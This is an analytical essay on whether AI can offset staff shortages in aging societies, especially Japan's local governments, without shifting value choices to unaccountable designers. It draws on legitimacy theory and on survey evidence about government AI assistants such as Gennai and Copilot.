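# Can AI restore state capacity in aging societies without technocratic rule?

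## State capacity, legitimacy and technocratic rule

As the populations of many rich countries age, more people draw pensions, need care and file claims, while fewer people of working age are available to process those claims and provide care. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of this work, such as calculating taxes and benefits, selecting files for inspection, drafting letters and writing medical notes. Supporters hope that AI will make up for the missing staff and restore public services. Critics fear that the people who design and run the software will end up making decisions that voters believed they had entrusted to elected politicians. Assessing these views requires some concepts from political science and administrative law.

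### What a capable state can do

State capacity is a government's ability to do what it has decided to do, such as collect taxes, pay benefits and provide care. Scholars also define the term in many other ways. Hanson and Sigman (2021) reviewed these definitions in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* and found that many centre on the ability to implement goals. They distinguished three dimensions of state capacity: extractive (raising revenue), coercive (keeping order and defending borders) and administrative (developing policy, delivering services and regulating business).

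Coercion matters least to the problems of an aging welfare state, while raising revenue matters a great deal. To collect taxes, a state has to reach its population, keep records on it, employ collectors it can trust and enforce payment against people who refuse. Because taxation draws on so many abilities, many researchers use it as a stand-in for state capacity as a whole.

Administrative capacity includes both administering rules, such as deciding whether a man qualifies for a care allowance, and providing services, such as sending someone to wash and dress him every morning. Software might make the eligibility decision much faster without helping at all with the washing and dressing.

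Capacity is also different from political choice. Suppose a town has a long waiting list for home care. The office may be unable to process the applications fast enough, or the council may have paid for only 200 places. Only the first is a lack of capacity. This is why Hanson and Sigman advise against measuring capacity by its effects on society: a researcher who does so may mistake a decision not to act for an inability to act. They also separate capacity from regime type, since the power a state can project is distinct from the say its citizens have in using it. A dictatorship can collect taxes on time, for example, so a government can become more capable without becoming more or less democratic.

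### From voter to official

In a parliamentary democracy, authority passes down a chain. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries since 1945, divides the chain into four steps: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet among its own members, and ministers to civil servants. In a welfare state, a minister usually hands the running of pensions or taxes to an agency, where an official decides individual cases. Accountability should run the other way, with the official answering to the agency, the agency to the minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters.

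Control weakens as it passes down a hierarchy, because whoever delegates a task can't watch all of it and usually knows less about it than the person doing it. Those at the bottom are left with discretion, the room a law gives whoever applies it to choose between several lawful decisions. This definition follows *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) of the Council of Europe, Europe's main human rights organisation, on how public authorities should use such power.

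A retired woman in Germany might send two requests to her local social office. The first is for a monthly top-up to her small pension, which she has a legal right to if her income and savings are low enough. The second is for help with a one-off cost that the relevant statute says the office "may" cover, which gives the office discretion. Under German law, people have a right to social benefits unless the legislature has expressly given the office discretion (*§ 38 SGB I*, reproduced by Lexmea).

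If she meets the conditions for the top-up, the office must pay, and she can enforce payment by filing an objection and then a lawsuit. For the one-off cost, she can insist only that the office use its discretion without error, as beta Institut's *Rechtsanspruch und Ermessen* (2026) explains. That discretion may cover whether to act at all and in what form, according to a glossary entry by the welfare organisation Caritas (Caritas' *Ermessen*). A court reviews whether the office stayed within the law, not whether another decision would have been more sensible.

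Even the top-up requires judgment. Someone has to decide whether her bank statements are complete, whether an irregular gift from her son counts as income, and whose file to open first. In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013) cites the legal scholar Keith Hawkins's point that nobody can apply a rule without interpreting it and judging whether it is relevant. Hupe also shows that academic disciplines see the official who does this differently. Lawyers see a rule-follower with delegated authority, economists an agent whose interests may differ from the employer's, and sociologists a professional using trained judgment. In the political view, the official is a public actor who must pursue public values within limits set by a legitimate authority.

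### Why people accept a decision

If the office turns the woman down, why should she accept the decision? In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) bases an answer on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Government by the people has input legitimacy, meaning that citizens accept a decision because they had a say in it. Government for the people has output legitimacy, meaning that they accept government because it solves problems they couldn't solve alone or through the market.

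Scharpf thinks neither voting nor effective government is enough by itself to make rule legitimate. A majority can be hostile to a minority, so a vote creates a duty to obey only if the majority also cares about the minority's welfare. But if everybody has to agree first, nothing may get done. An effective government can also use its power to benefit office holders and their friends, so Scharpf counts constitutional rights, independent courts and accountability to voters among the conditions of output legitimacy.

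The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added another source of legitimacy, the process between the vote and the result. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* calls it "throughput" and describes it as governing *with* the people. Throughput, or procedural legitimacy, means that people accept government because it makes decisions openly and fairly and lets them challenge the outcome. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, list accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness as its main standards. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood point out that good procedure can't make up for poor results or a lack of participation, although bad procedure can discredit both results and participation.

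For the woman in the example, input legitimacy comes from having voted for the parliament that set the income limit, and output legitimacy comes from money that arrives on time. If the office refuses her, procedural legitimacy depends on whether it writes to give her the reasons and tell her where to object. Scharpf's argument is about what justifies obedience. Opinion surveys measure whether people accept what governments do, and people can be content with an arrangement that nobody could justify to them or angry about a fair one.

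### A test for technocratic rule

The American inventor William H. Smyth coined the word "technocracy" in 1919 for rule by scientists and engineers. Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, traces how loosely people have used it since, for rule by bureaucrats, for elites in general, and even for the belief that policy needs evidence. Most uses share the idea of power exercised through special knowledge or justified by it.

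That core is too broad to be a useful test, because it would count any tax inspector who knows the tax code better than the taxpayer as a technocrat. *Will vs. Reason* (Caramani 2017) is more useful because it describes technocrats as choosing society's goals as well as the means of reaching them. Under party government, by contrast, parties offer rival goals, and voters choose between them and later punish or reward the result. Technocratic rule, then, is government in which experts or system designers make value choices that elected bodies should make, and voters cannot hold them to account. We can check any particular system against this definition by asking who makes the value choice, who can see it, and who can reverse it.

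Software that flags benefit claims for fraud inspection gives each claim a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which a claim goes to an inspector. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also puts more honest people under suspicion. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but they can't settle how many honest pensioners it is right to investigate for each fraudster caught. If the minister sets the threshold, publishes its effects and has to defend it in a parliament that can change it, elected politicians are governing with a tool that experts built. It is technocratic rule on all three counts if a programmer at the supplier picked the threshold as a default, nobody outside the company knows what it is, and the contract makes any change too expensive.

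Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. A parliament may knowingly leave a choice of value to experts, as many have done with interest rates and central banks. Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites Peter Hall's phrase for the urge to do this, the "technocratic temptation". But as long as parliament can see what the experts do and can take the power back, it has delegated the choice and still controls it. Software makes the matter harder, since a choice of value can slip into a design without anyone having decided to delegate it. (Researchers call an agency where this has gone far, so that the designers hold the discretion, a system-level bureaucracy.)

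No parliament settles every case itself, so it would be unfair to compare AI with one that does. Unelected officials already hold a great deal of discretion. Hupe quotes Michael Lipsky, who coined the term "street-level bureaucracy" for the work of teachers, police officers and welfare staff, and who concluded that their discretion "cannot be eradicated". Hupe gives the example of a French welfare office where staff who have doubts about a file ask one another what they would do before anyone goes to a manager. Overloaded officials also fall back on routines and shortcuts, and at worst on stereotypes and favoritism. All of this is hard for their superiors to see.

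A threshold in a computer program is easier to inspect than the way five hundred caseworkers use their discretion, provided that somebody has the right to inspect it. But a harsh threshold wrongs everyone who falls on the wrong side of it, whereas caseworkers differ, so the harm done by a harsh one is limited to a single caseload.

### Four kinds of system

"AI in government" covers software of very different kinds, and the woman's claim could meet all of them.

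- Rule-based automation applies written rules to a case without learning from data. A program takes her pension, rent and savings and works out the top-up. Given the same facts it always produces the same sum, and a lawyer can check each step against the statute.
- A predictive model scores people or cases by learning from past ones. It might rate her claim as likely to contain an error because it resembles earlier claims that did. The score is a probability and proves nothing about her, so the model will produce some false positives, meaning cases that it flags wrongly.
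- An AI assistant is a language model that officials use to draft, search and summarize. It could condense forty pages of medical letters for her caseworker and draft the reply. The caseworker still decides, though perhaps after reading only the summary.
- An AI agent is a language model that carries out several steps of a task itself, using other software. It could look up her pension record, notice that the rent certificate is missing, write to her for it and put a finished decision in front of the caseworker.

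Governments have so far mostly used older kinds of AI. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), examined 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government. These often relied on written rules or established machine learning, while language models and other generative AI were less common.

How much a system decides is separate from how it works. A simple rule-based program can decide a claim without human involvement, while a very advanced language model may only tidy up a letter. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative law, distinguishes decisions that software supports from decisions that an authority hands over to software completely. The handbook argues that neither the degree of automation nor the type of technology should matter much in law. Because nobody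 can hold a machine accountable, it argues, authorities should treat a machine's decisions exactly as if officials had made them.

### Two expectations

Some expect a capable government to earn consent. People judge the state largely by whether their pensions arrive and someone answers the phone, so if AI lets a shrinking workforce maintain these services, output legitimacy should rise. The OECD says governments need AI to meet growing demands and strengthen trust, and it considers failure to use AI a risk in itself. It cites an Alan Turing Institute estimate that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom, though this is an estimate of potential automation, not of savings achieved.

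Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that well-designed AI systems could make government more transparent, because software can keep complete, searchable records of how an office reached each decision. Their conditions are that a clear line of human accountability remains, that officials can verify that the system works correctly, and that authorities do not use AI where it would damage legitimacy or the long-term stability of the service.

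The opposite expectation is that efficiency moves power out of democratic reach. Schmitz and Bryson themselves describe how this could happen. Responsibility can disappear in what they call an "ethics sink", where neither the official nor the software seems to have made the decision. They blame such sinks on bad design and do not think AI makes them inevitable. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they also argue that a mixture of moral outlooks among civil servants keeps an administration steady, partly because somebody will question a bad instruction, and that widespread use of similar systems would reduce this variety. The supplier may also go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or use a government's dependence to put pressure on it.

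These expectations are less opposed than they look. If good results can make up for a lack of participation, better services might keep people from noticing that a decision has moved away from their elected representatives. A country could pay pensions on time and keep its pensioners satisfied while using a fraud threshold that no member of its parliament has ever seen. Satisfaction surveys would pick up the punctual payments and the satisfied pensioners, but learning about the threshold requires asking who set it and who can change it.

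## How aging drains a government's capacity to administer

Some countries are aging much faster than others. In 2017, Japan's interior ministry compared several countries in slides for a study group, using United Nations projections. The share of people aged 65 or over was projected to rise between 2015 and 2040 from 26.0% to 34.3% in Japan, and from 13.0% to 31.2% in South Korea. It would reach at least 30% in Germany, Italy and Spain, but stay below that in France, Britain, Sweden and the United States. Japan is the oldest of these countries, and its ministries have published extensively on how aging affects the local offices that run most services for older people.

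### Where the capacity goes

The largest generation of local government officials in Japan was born in the early 1970s, when the country had more than two million births a year, and will have retired by about 2040. In its first report (April 2018), the study group calculated that replacing them one for one would require 2.4% of a much smaller generation to work in general local administration at the peak of the retirements. The share at the time of the report was 1.2% to 1.5% of each age group.

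How much smaller the incoming generation will be depends on the birth year used. The study group used 2017, when 950,000 babies were born, and wrote that the generation entering work around 2040 would be about half the size of the one leaving. A successor group wrote "about a third" in the ministry's *Report of the Study Group on Sustainable Local Administration and Finance* (2025). In the slides *Municipal Digital Transformation, Including the Use of AI*, ministry official Ishikawa (2026) pairs that fraction with the 730,000 births of 2023. Those children will be only 17 in 2040, so a half is about right for 2040 and a third for the years just after. Births have also fallen faster than forecasters expected in 2017, reaching 690,000 in 2024 rather than around 2046.

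When experienced staff retire, small offices struggle to rebuild the experience they lose. The 2025 group interviewed about twenty local governments and found that small towns inspect so few care providers that their staff never get much practice. Some towns have no engineers left, so general clerks write the specifications for road repairs and can't tell whether the specifications are right.

Private employers want the same people. Transport, construction, nursing and care are all short of staff. About 60% of Japan's IT engineers work in the Tokyo area. Ishikawa counts 189 municipalities with 50,000 or fewer residents that each have at most one official responsible for IT and digitization, including nine that have none. The towns that most need to automate are therefore badly placed to choose a system, let alone check what it does.

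Lack of money is a less certain part of the problem. Japanese municipalities rely mainly on residents' tax and property tax, and the first report warned that revenue from both would fall as the best-paid age groups shrink and land prices drop. This hasn't yet caused a general revenue shortage. *The Fiscal 2026 Local Finance Plan* (Tobita, 2026) describes a record budget, a much smaller financing gap and a second year without the special bonds that used to cover that gap. But some of the budget increase only covers higher wages and prices, and national totals are a poor guide to the finances of a village that is losing taxpayers.

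The growing number of cases is the clearest pressure. In Japan, anyone who wants to use the compulsory long-term care insurance must first have their needs assessed. The number of people certified as needing care or support rose from 2.56 million in March 2001 to 6.94 million in March 2023. Each assessment involves a home visit, a doctor's opinion and a panel of health and care professionals, and families and care providers call in between to ask how the application is going. By 2040 the number of people over 85, who need the most care, will be double that of 2015, according to a later ministry forecast. However, there will be fewer pupils to teach, and the study group expected demand for outpatient treatment to fall nationally even as demand for hospital beds and care rose.

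### The town hall with half the staff

In September 2017, the interior minister, Seiko Noda, announced a study group on municipalities in 2040. Imai (2018) recounts in *On the Report of the Municipal Strategy 2040 Study Group* that the group first met during the upheaval around a snap election. Its second report, published in July 2018, became famous for the goal that a municipality should be able to do its job with half its present staff.

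To get there, the group wanted every municipality to automate all the clerical work that AI and robotics could do, so that officials could concentrate on planning and on serving residents directly. Towns would also share scarce specialists and replace much of their custom-built software with common systems. The group described local government as an operating system on which the ministries' policies run as applications. It was surprisingly optimistic about the shortage. It pointed out that Japan's postwar boom had begun with new factory equipment on burnt ground, and suggested that a country that had to automate early might see a similar boom.

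The figure of one half came from comparing the sizes of two generations, not from forecasting how many staff towns would have. The first report did include a rough staffing projection, but it used a formula that estimates a local government's staff from its population and area alone. The ministry compared the formula's results for the 2013 population and the projected 2040 population. This shows how many people a shrunken town would employ if it were staffed like today's small towns. Because the formula doesn't account for age, a town of 20,000 gets the same number of officials whether 500 or 2,000 of its residents are over 85.

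A generation half the size also does not mean a workforce half the size, because an office employs people from about forty birth years at once. Japan had 75.09 million people of working age in 2020, and the 2025 group cites a projection of 55.40 million for 2050. If local government kept the same share of them, it would lose about 26% of its staff. The figure of one half is better read as a stress test than as a prediction. The ministry is now careful about such numbers. In material for its staffing study group (July 2026), it says that similar towns can use its statistical indicators to compare themselves, but that the indicators do not give the "correct" headcount, which depends on residents' demands, legal duties, local finances and policy choices.

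The plan met immediate opposition. Sakakibara (2019), in *Regional Revitalization and the Municipal Strategy 2040 Concept*, objected that it described towns in the language of information technology and seemed to abandon the ideal of local self-government. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations also issued an opinion on the plan from the standpoint of human rights and local autonomy. In June 2020, a government advisory council recommended digitization, AI and standard systems, alongside cooperation with community groups and companies, according to a summary by the city of Sanyo-Onoda.

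By 2025 towns were already short of specialists, so the new study group treated the shortage as a current problem rather than a future one. It went through ten fields of local administration, task by task, and sorted the possible responses into four types: do less, pool the work, let others do it, and raise productivity, which includes using digital technology. The group also found that small towns lack candidates for their councils, which directly affects who will oversee any software the towns buy.

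### Staff, cases and minutes

If an office has N officials who each work h hours a year, and it must decide K cases a year, it has N × h / K hours per case. If staff changes by a factor of S and caseload by a factor of C, the time per case changes by a factor of S/C.

With 20% fewer staff and 10% more cases, the number of staff per case falls to 0.8/1.1, or about 73% of its earlier level. A claim that used to take an hour has to be finished in about 44 minutes.

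| Change in staff | Change in cases | Change in time per case |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | +10% | −27% |
| −26% | +10% | −33% |
| −50% | none | −50% |
| −50% | +10% | −55% |

These results assume that officials work the same hours as before, cases are no harder and no backlog builds up. They also assume that all the work in a case is equally easy to speed up, which it isn't. The 2025 group thought software could do much of the chasing of doctors and answering of calls in a care assessment, but somebody would still have to visit the applicant at home. If the visit takes up 40% of the time and can't be shortened, the rest of the work has to shrink by about 45% just to reach the 27% overall.

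### Are the offices really emptying?

On the whole, aging has not so far been the main reason Japan's local governments have lost staff. The ministry's *Summary of the 2024 Local Government Staffing Survey* (2024) shows that they cut their staff from 3.28 million in 1994 to 2.74 million in 2016, before the number rose to 2.81 million in 2024. The long fall was largely a choice, which the first report attributes to administrative reform. Low recruitment in those years is also why officials born in the early 1970s now stand out so much in the age distribution. Hanson and Sigman warn against mistaking this kind of decision for an inability.

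Japan's local governments gained about 7,700 staff over the two years to April 2025, although the total fell by 2,451 in the second year, to 2,809,298. The yearly changes are hard to interpret because Japan is raising the retirement age for officials in steps, so for now people reach it only every other year. Hardly anyone reached it before the April 2024 count, when staff rose by 10,153, and many did before the April 2025 count. General administration staff grew by 0.3% even in the second year, with more people for child protection, digitization, disaster prevention and welfare. The government's *Key Points of the Fiscal 2026 Personnel Budget* sets out plans for further small staff increases at both national and local level. The Dutch civil service also grew before its government turned to job cuts.

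An office can add staff and still fall behind if its duties grow faster. In Kagawa prefecture, the number of municipal staff per 10,000 residents rose from 110.1 in 2015 to 122.8 in 2024, according to the prefecture's staffing table. The population shrank while the towns took on more people. That may reflect heavier needs, or only that a town still has to run its water system and keep its registers after losing a tenth of its residents. Headcounts are consistent with both explanations, so processing times and backlogs would be better evidence of a loss of capacity.

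Shortages also differ widely by occupation. Japan's economy ministry expects the country to have 2.14 million more office workers than it needs in 2040, but 3.26 million too few AI and robotics specialists and 2.81 million too few production workers, as reported in Xinhua's *Japan projects shortage of 3.26m workers in AI, robotics by 2040* (2025). An official forecast from 2015, reproduced in the interior ministry's overview of the two 2018 reports, had already projected a shortage of 377,000 care workers by 2025. *Projecting Labor Supply and Demand for Human Capital Management* (Matsuoka and Hayakawa, 2026) projects a shortage of about 11 million workers of all kinds by 2040, most severe among essential workers and in rural areas.

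This complicates the case for AI in the town hall. Language models and rule-based programs are best at paperwork, which Japan may have too many people to do, and they can't do physical care such as lifting someone out of bed. Yet the interior ministry also fears a shortage of ordinary administrators. Both forecasts could come true, because a national surplus of clerks doesn't mean that any of them will live in a mountain village or accept the pay there. But a projected surplus does suggest that some towns' staff shortages seem demographic when the towns are actually struggling to recruit.

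### What a government could do instead

Simpler rules are the cheapest remedy. Japanese municipalities pay nurseries under a scheme of supplements and deductions so complicated that staff in small towns spend their time answering questions about it. The 2025 group concluded that a computer system could do the calculations, but that the scheme also needed simplifying. Some tasks could be eliminated. For example, a city of about 50,000 people makes around a hundred payments a year to a health insurance clearing body with money from the prefecture, which could pay the body directly. But the national government keeps creating work by asking local governments to draw up plans under recent laws on children, plastics, food waste and dementia. Complicated rules also often exist because someone wanted to treat an unusual case fairly.

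Merging municipalities, or having them share offices, spreads fixed costs and gives specialists enough work to maintain their skills. More than half of Japan's municipalities already share the panels that decide care assessments. Despite a wave of mergers in the 2000s, the 2018 group expected 28 Japanese municipalities to have fewer than 500 residents by 2040, compared with seven before the mergers. Voluntary cooperation has mostly been limited to easy things such as joint events and opening facilities to neighbours, and the towns in the most trouble often have no time to plan it. Sharing also makes it less clear who is accountable to whom. The current advisory council on local government is due to consider what local assemblies should do once the work happens further from residents. Uno (2025), in *Redesigning State and Local Government in an Age of Population Decline*, reports a proposal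 to make the state responsible for financing standard services and give towns limited responsibility for extras, though participants in the discussion doubted that anyone could separate the two.

Immigration would help most where the work is physical. Forecasters expect the number of foreign residents in Japan to rise from 3.76 million in 2024 to 7.29 million in 2050. But the population forecasts behind the staffing worries already include migration, so those people are not extra workers. Japan also has to compete for them with South Korea and China, while birth rates are falling and wages are catching up in the countries they come from. *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026) lists political and legal limits on immigration among the reasons East Asian governments, including South Korea's, have turned to AI.

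Later retirement works quickly, as the jump in staff in 2024 suggests, and it retains experienced people. But it only postpones their departure, and while they stay, an office that isn't growing has fewer openings for recruits. The Japanese government has had to create temporary extra posts in the national civil service so that ministries can keep hiring.

Japan is trying to solve its recruitment problem with higher pay. Its planned spending on public staff rises from 26.5 to 29.7 trillion yen in fiscal 2026. About 2 trillion of the increase comes from moving the cost of some local staff from one budget heading to another, so the actual increase is nearer 1.2 trillion, and not all of that is pay rises. Higher pay can draw clerks from a private sector that may have too many, but a town that outbids a hospital for a nurse doesn't give the country more nurses. Richer towns can also outbid poorer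 ones for staff.

Together, these measures can greatly reduce the problem, even without software. The office that was to lose 20% of its staff and gain 10% more cases would have to cut the time per case by 27%. If later retirement and better pay held the staff loss to 15%, and simpler rules removed a tenth of the cases, the required cut would be 14%. But these measures are politically difficult because someone has to defend a merger, a pay rise, a simpler but rougher benefit or more immigration in an assembly, while a town can often buy software without such a debate.

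## AI assistants in ministries and town halls

AI assistants are among the easiest kinds of AI for a government to introduce, because officials still sign the decisions and so, on paper, still make them. Japan, Britain and France have tried assistants in government offices and published figures on the time they save. Many of these figures are based on users' own estimates.

### From request to signature

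Suppose a woman writes to her town hall to ask whether her mother will keep a care allowance during a six-week hospital stay. An official who uses an assistant to answer her goes through five steps, each of which can introduce errors.

1. The request. The official pastes in the letter and asks for a reply. If he forgets to mention that the mother already spent a month in hospital this year, the reply will ignore it. If he asks for a letter explaining why the allowance stops, he will probably get one, whether or not it does stop.
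2. Retrieval. The software has already cut laws, manuals and past files into short passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the request and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. It may pick last year's version of a rule, or a rule without the exception that comes two paragraphs later. A past file may also contain a mistake that nobody noticed at the time.
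3. The draft. The language model writes a reply from the request and the passages. It may drop a condition or invent a rule that sounds right.
4. The check. The official compares the draft with the sources. An invented rule is easy to catch if he looks it up. An omission is harder, because he would have to read the whole file to notice what a summary lacks, and the summary was supposed to save him from doing that.
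5. The signature. He or his superior signs, and the town answers for the letter as if he had written every word. The signature looks the same whether the check took ten minutes or ten seconds.

Better language models mostly help with the third step. They may also flag passages that look outdated, but they can't supply a fact that nobody gave them.

The check also determines how much time the official saves. Suppose a letter used to take 30 minutes. With the assistant, the request takes 3 minutes and the check 10, and one draft in five is so poor that he writes the letter himself, which adds an average of 6 minutes per letter. He saves 30 − 3 − 10 − 6 = 11 minutes per letter. If he skips the check, he saves 27 minutes, but one letter in five goes out with a serious error. A study that measures time but not quality would therefore show careless use saving more than twice as much time as careful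 use.

### Gennai, Japan's government assistant

Japan's Digital Agency, which leads the government's digitization, gave its own staff an AI assistant called Gennai in May 2025. A year later it extended Gennai to about 180,000 employees across all ministries in a pilot that will run until March 2027. In *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI"*, the agency justifies the pilot partly by the labor shortage, which it says has made AI "indispensable to maintain our public services".

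About 100,000 employees had access by the end of May 2026, according to the agency's *Roll-out of Government AI Gennai* (2026). The defense ministry, the health and labor ministry and the regional tax offices were among those that did not get it until June or later. The supplementary budget for the whole government AI program was 4.4 billion yen, or about 24,000 yen per employee in the pilot, though some of it paid for datasets and new applications.

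By September 2026 Gennai had more than 40 applications. Many are general tools for chatting, translating, summarizing or transcribing meetings. Others are for particular government tasks, such as researching legal questions or searching past government answers in parliament. Several answer questions about the manuals for internal systems, such as the one for travel expenses. Another converts what Japanese officials call "god Excel", spreadsheets laid out to look good on paper, into tables that software can process.

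Two applications come closer to political or legal judgment. When a citizen requests government documents, the first looks up similar court rulings and review board opinions and analyses whether the law allows the ministry to withhold information. The second, on trial since October 30, 2026, drafts ministers' answers to parliament, which is the most politically sensitive use. News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads* reports that the agency says officials will remain responsible for the final answers.

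Gennai is only partly the closed network it has been described as, because one of its newer tools can open any website. The agency's *On the Use of the Generative AI "Gennai" within Government* (2026) explains that the models run in data centers in Japan, on cloud services that have passed a government security assessment. Contracts forbid suppliers to train their models on what officials enter. Officials may enter information up to the second of the government's confidentiality levels, subject to their own ministry's rules.

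The agency is also collecting an estimated 18 million pages of documents for the retrieval step, including the official gazette from 1947 onward. Most of the work so far has used foreign models, but models from five Japanese companies are being tested.

### What users do, and what they report

The best data on use come from Gennai's first three months, May to July 2025, when only the Digital Agency had it. The agency's *Use of Generative AI by Digital Agency Staff* (2025) counted prompts in the system's logs instead of surveying staff. About 950 of the 1,200 employees tried Gennai, but no more than 385, less than a third of the staff, used it in any one week. Of those who tried it, 184 used it at least 100 times and 178 used it fewer than five times. Half of the division directors, who must approve much of the drafting, never used it.

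Weekly prompts fell from a peak of 6,907 in late May to 3,093 at the end of July. The agency suggests several reasons, including staff transfers, the parliamentary calendar and users learning to get results with fewer prompts, but the logs can't show which of them explain the drop.

In a survey of 110 employees at the end of the period, 87 said Gennai made their work more efficient. Some complained that it stated false things as fact, gave wrong answers even when they pointed it to the right source, or produced minutes with almost no content. One noted that parliament sometimes takes more than a month to put its minutes online, so a search for past answers misses the latest ones. The missing parliamentary minutes are a retrieval problem, but many of the other complaints concerned the models. Staff could choose between Amazon's Nova Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,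 and several said the models were already old.

By the next survey, in August and September 2026, Gennai offered much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic has since released stronger ones. The survey had 6,439 respondents from across the government. The 3,078 who used Gennai at least once a week estimated how it had changed their weekly working time on the tasks where they used it, and the agency calculated an average saving of 1.83 hours a week from their answers (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *Government AI "Gennai": 71.7% of Users Satisfied*, 2026).

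It did so by assigning each range its midpoint. The 35.1% who ticked "one to three hours" counted as saving two hours, the 10.9% who ticked "three to five" as saving four, and so on:

0.351 × 2 + 0.109 × 4 + 0.052 × 7.5 + 0.032 × 10 − 0.006 × 2 − 0.001 × 3 ≈ 1.83

The last two terms represent the few people whose work took longer. Everyone who answered "about the same" or "don't know" counted as zero. If each person had saved only the low end of the range they ticked, the average would be about 1.2 hours.

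Jiji Press's *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026) reported that government employees had cut their work by an average of 110 minutes a week, but didn't mention that this applied only to weekly users of Gennai. More than half of the respondents used it rarely or never. If they saved nothing, the average across all respondents is about 52 minutes, or roughly 2% of a 40-hour week. The average for the whole government may be even lower, because only about 3.6% of the 180,000 employees responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

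Even weekly users of Gennai report saving less than 5% of their week, far short of the 27% per case that the shrinking office in the earlier example had to save. Some tasks sped up far more, but they make up only part of anyone's job. One respondent wrote that producing guidelines in-house now took about three months, compared with six to twelve when contractors did it.

The survey also relied on users' impressions to assess quality. Nearly half of the weekly users said they could produce first drafts faster. About 31% said they had received inaccurate or unreliable answers, and 20% said they had to correct output before using it. The survey didn't compare documents written with and without Gennai, so it can't show whether the finished work got better or worse.

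Staff who rarely or never used Gennai most often said they didn't know how. The next most common reason was that they regularly used another AI service, which may save them time that a survey about Gennai doesn't measure. Some staff also worried that their offices would give them the work of colleagues who wouldn't use AI. AI would then help the office without helping the staff who use it best.

The agency's *Summary of Ministries' Regular Reports on Generative AI Systems* (2026) states that every ministry was using some generative AI by the end of 2025 and that none had reported a risk incident. This is mildly reassuring about leaks and scandals but weak evidence about ordinary errors, since ministries can report only mistakes that someone notices.

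### Speeches first, case files later

Local governments handle far more individual cases than ministries do, so assistants may be more useful there. Japan's interior ministry surveyed all 1,788 of the country's local governments in October 2025, and all replied. Its *Adoption of Generative AI in Local Governments* (2026) shows that all 47 prefectures and all 20 designated cities (big cities with extra powers) had adopted generative AI. Only 46% of the remaining municipalities had, although 88% were at least considering it. The places that most need to get more done with the staff they have are therefore the least likely to have an assistant.

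The most common use was drafting greetings and speeches, followed by summarizing minutes, preparing for questions in the local assembly and drafting emails. Replying to residents ranked sixth. One city of 58,000 people used AI to draft answers or prepare supporting material for up to 96% of more than 150 assembly questions.

Data protection probably explains part of this ranking, since the letter about the mother's care allowance contains a lot of personal data and a mayor's speech contains none. Of the local governments that have completed guidelines for generative AI, 654 allow officials to enter information of the lowest confidentiality level and 293 allow the second-lowest. Fewer than 60 allow either of the more sensitive categories, which cover information about residents.

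Most of these assistants also lack the retrieval step. The local governments reported 390 customized services and 1,353 uncustomized ones. In 329 cases, the customization consisted of letting the assistant consult local documents such as manuals and assembly minutes. An uncustomized assistant may write a good email, but it can use a town's own rules only if an official pastes them in or they are on the internet.

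Older forms of AI are still more widespread than generative AI, as they were in the OECD's review. The ministry's companion survey, *Promoting AI and RPA in Local Governments* (2026), which also covers software robots that copy data between systems, found that 62% of ordinary municipalities used non-generative AI, most often to transcribe speech.

Both surveys include examples of the hours that local governments say they saved:

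| Population | Task | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | Writing, including greetings and emails | From 190 to 51 hours a month |
| 94,000 | Writing small programs for office software | About 4,250 hours in total, partly expected |
| 175,000 | Analysing data | 103 hours in a two-month trial |
| 186,000 | Planning the town magazine | 288 hours a year, expected from 24 hours a month |
| 39,000 | Minutes, with speech recognition | 5,770 hours a year |

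The first example would free most of one full-time post in a small city, a large gain if it holds up. But these are not typical results. The ministry says it preferred examples with large savings and a stated percentage. Its summary also misreports the first example's saving as 51 hours, which is the time the work still takes. The correct saving is 139 hours.

The last example looks doubtful. The municipality calls 5,770 hours a 57.7% reduction, which implies that its staff previously spent exactly 10,000 hours a year on minutes. That is the work of about five full-time officials in a place with 39,000 residents. The round number also suggests that the baseline was an estimate. The "annual" savings in the companion survey include projections for the five months after October 2025.

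Local governments most often named inaccurate output as an obstacle to generative AI, followed by a lack of people to introduce it and fear of leaking confidential information. For older AI, the lack of people came first, with 826 mentions, and 571 local governments said they didn't know what the benefits would be. In a town with one IT official, that person would have to both introduce the system and find out whether it works.

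### Trials outside Japan

Britain shows how much the measurement method matters. In late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months. It reported in June 2025 that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 130 minutes a week, close to the 110 that Gennai's weekly users reported, and both figures are users' own estimates.

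The Department for Business and Trade also evaluated Copilot over the same months, with 1,000 licences. Its staff also liked the assistant and reported saving time. The department went further and compared users with non-users on a few set tasks. Users summarized reports faster and better. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse. In spreadsheet analysis they were slower and less accurate, even though users had reported saving time on data analysis. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

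I would be wrong to read that as proof that assistants don't help.

The comparison was small, and Copilot then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models, which are much weaker than current ones, particularly at working with data. Still, the result shows that people can believe they are saving time on a task that is taking them longer.

A French trial of an AI assistant for civil servants reported about 12% less time spent on writing and 16% less on summarizing. These savings apply only to the hours spent on those tasks, so an official who spends 30% of the week writing and 10% summarizing would save about 5% of the week (0.30 × 12% + 0.10 × 16%), or roughly two hours. That is in line with the Japanese and British estimates, but an official who spends most of the day visiting homes or talking to claimants would save much less.

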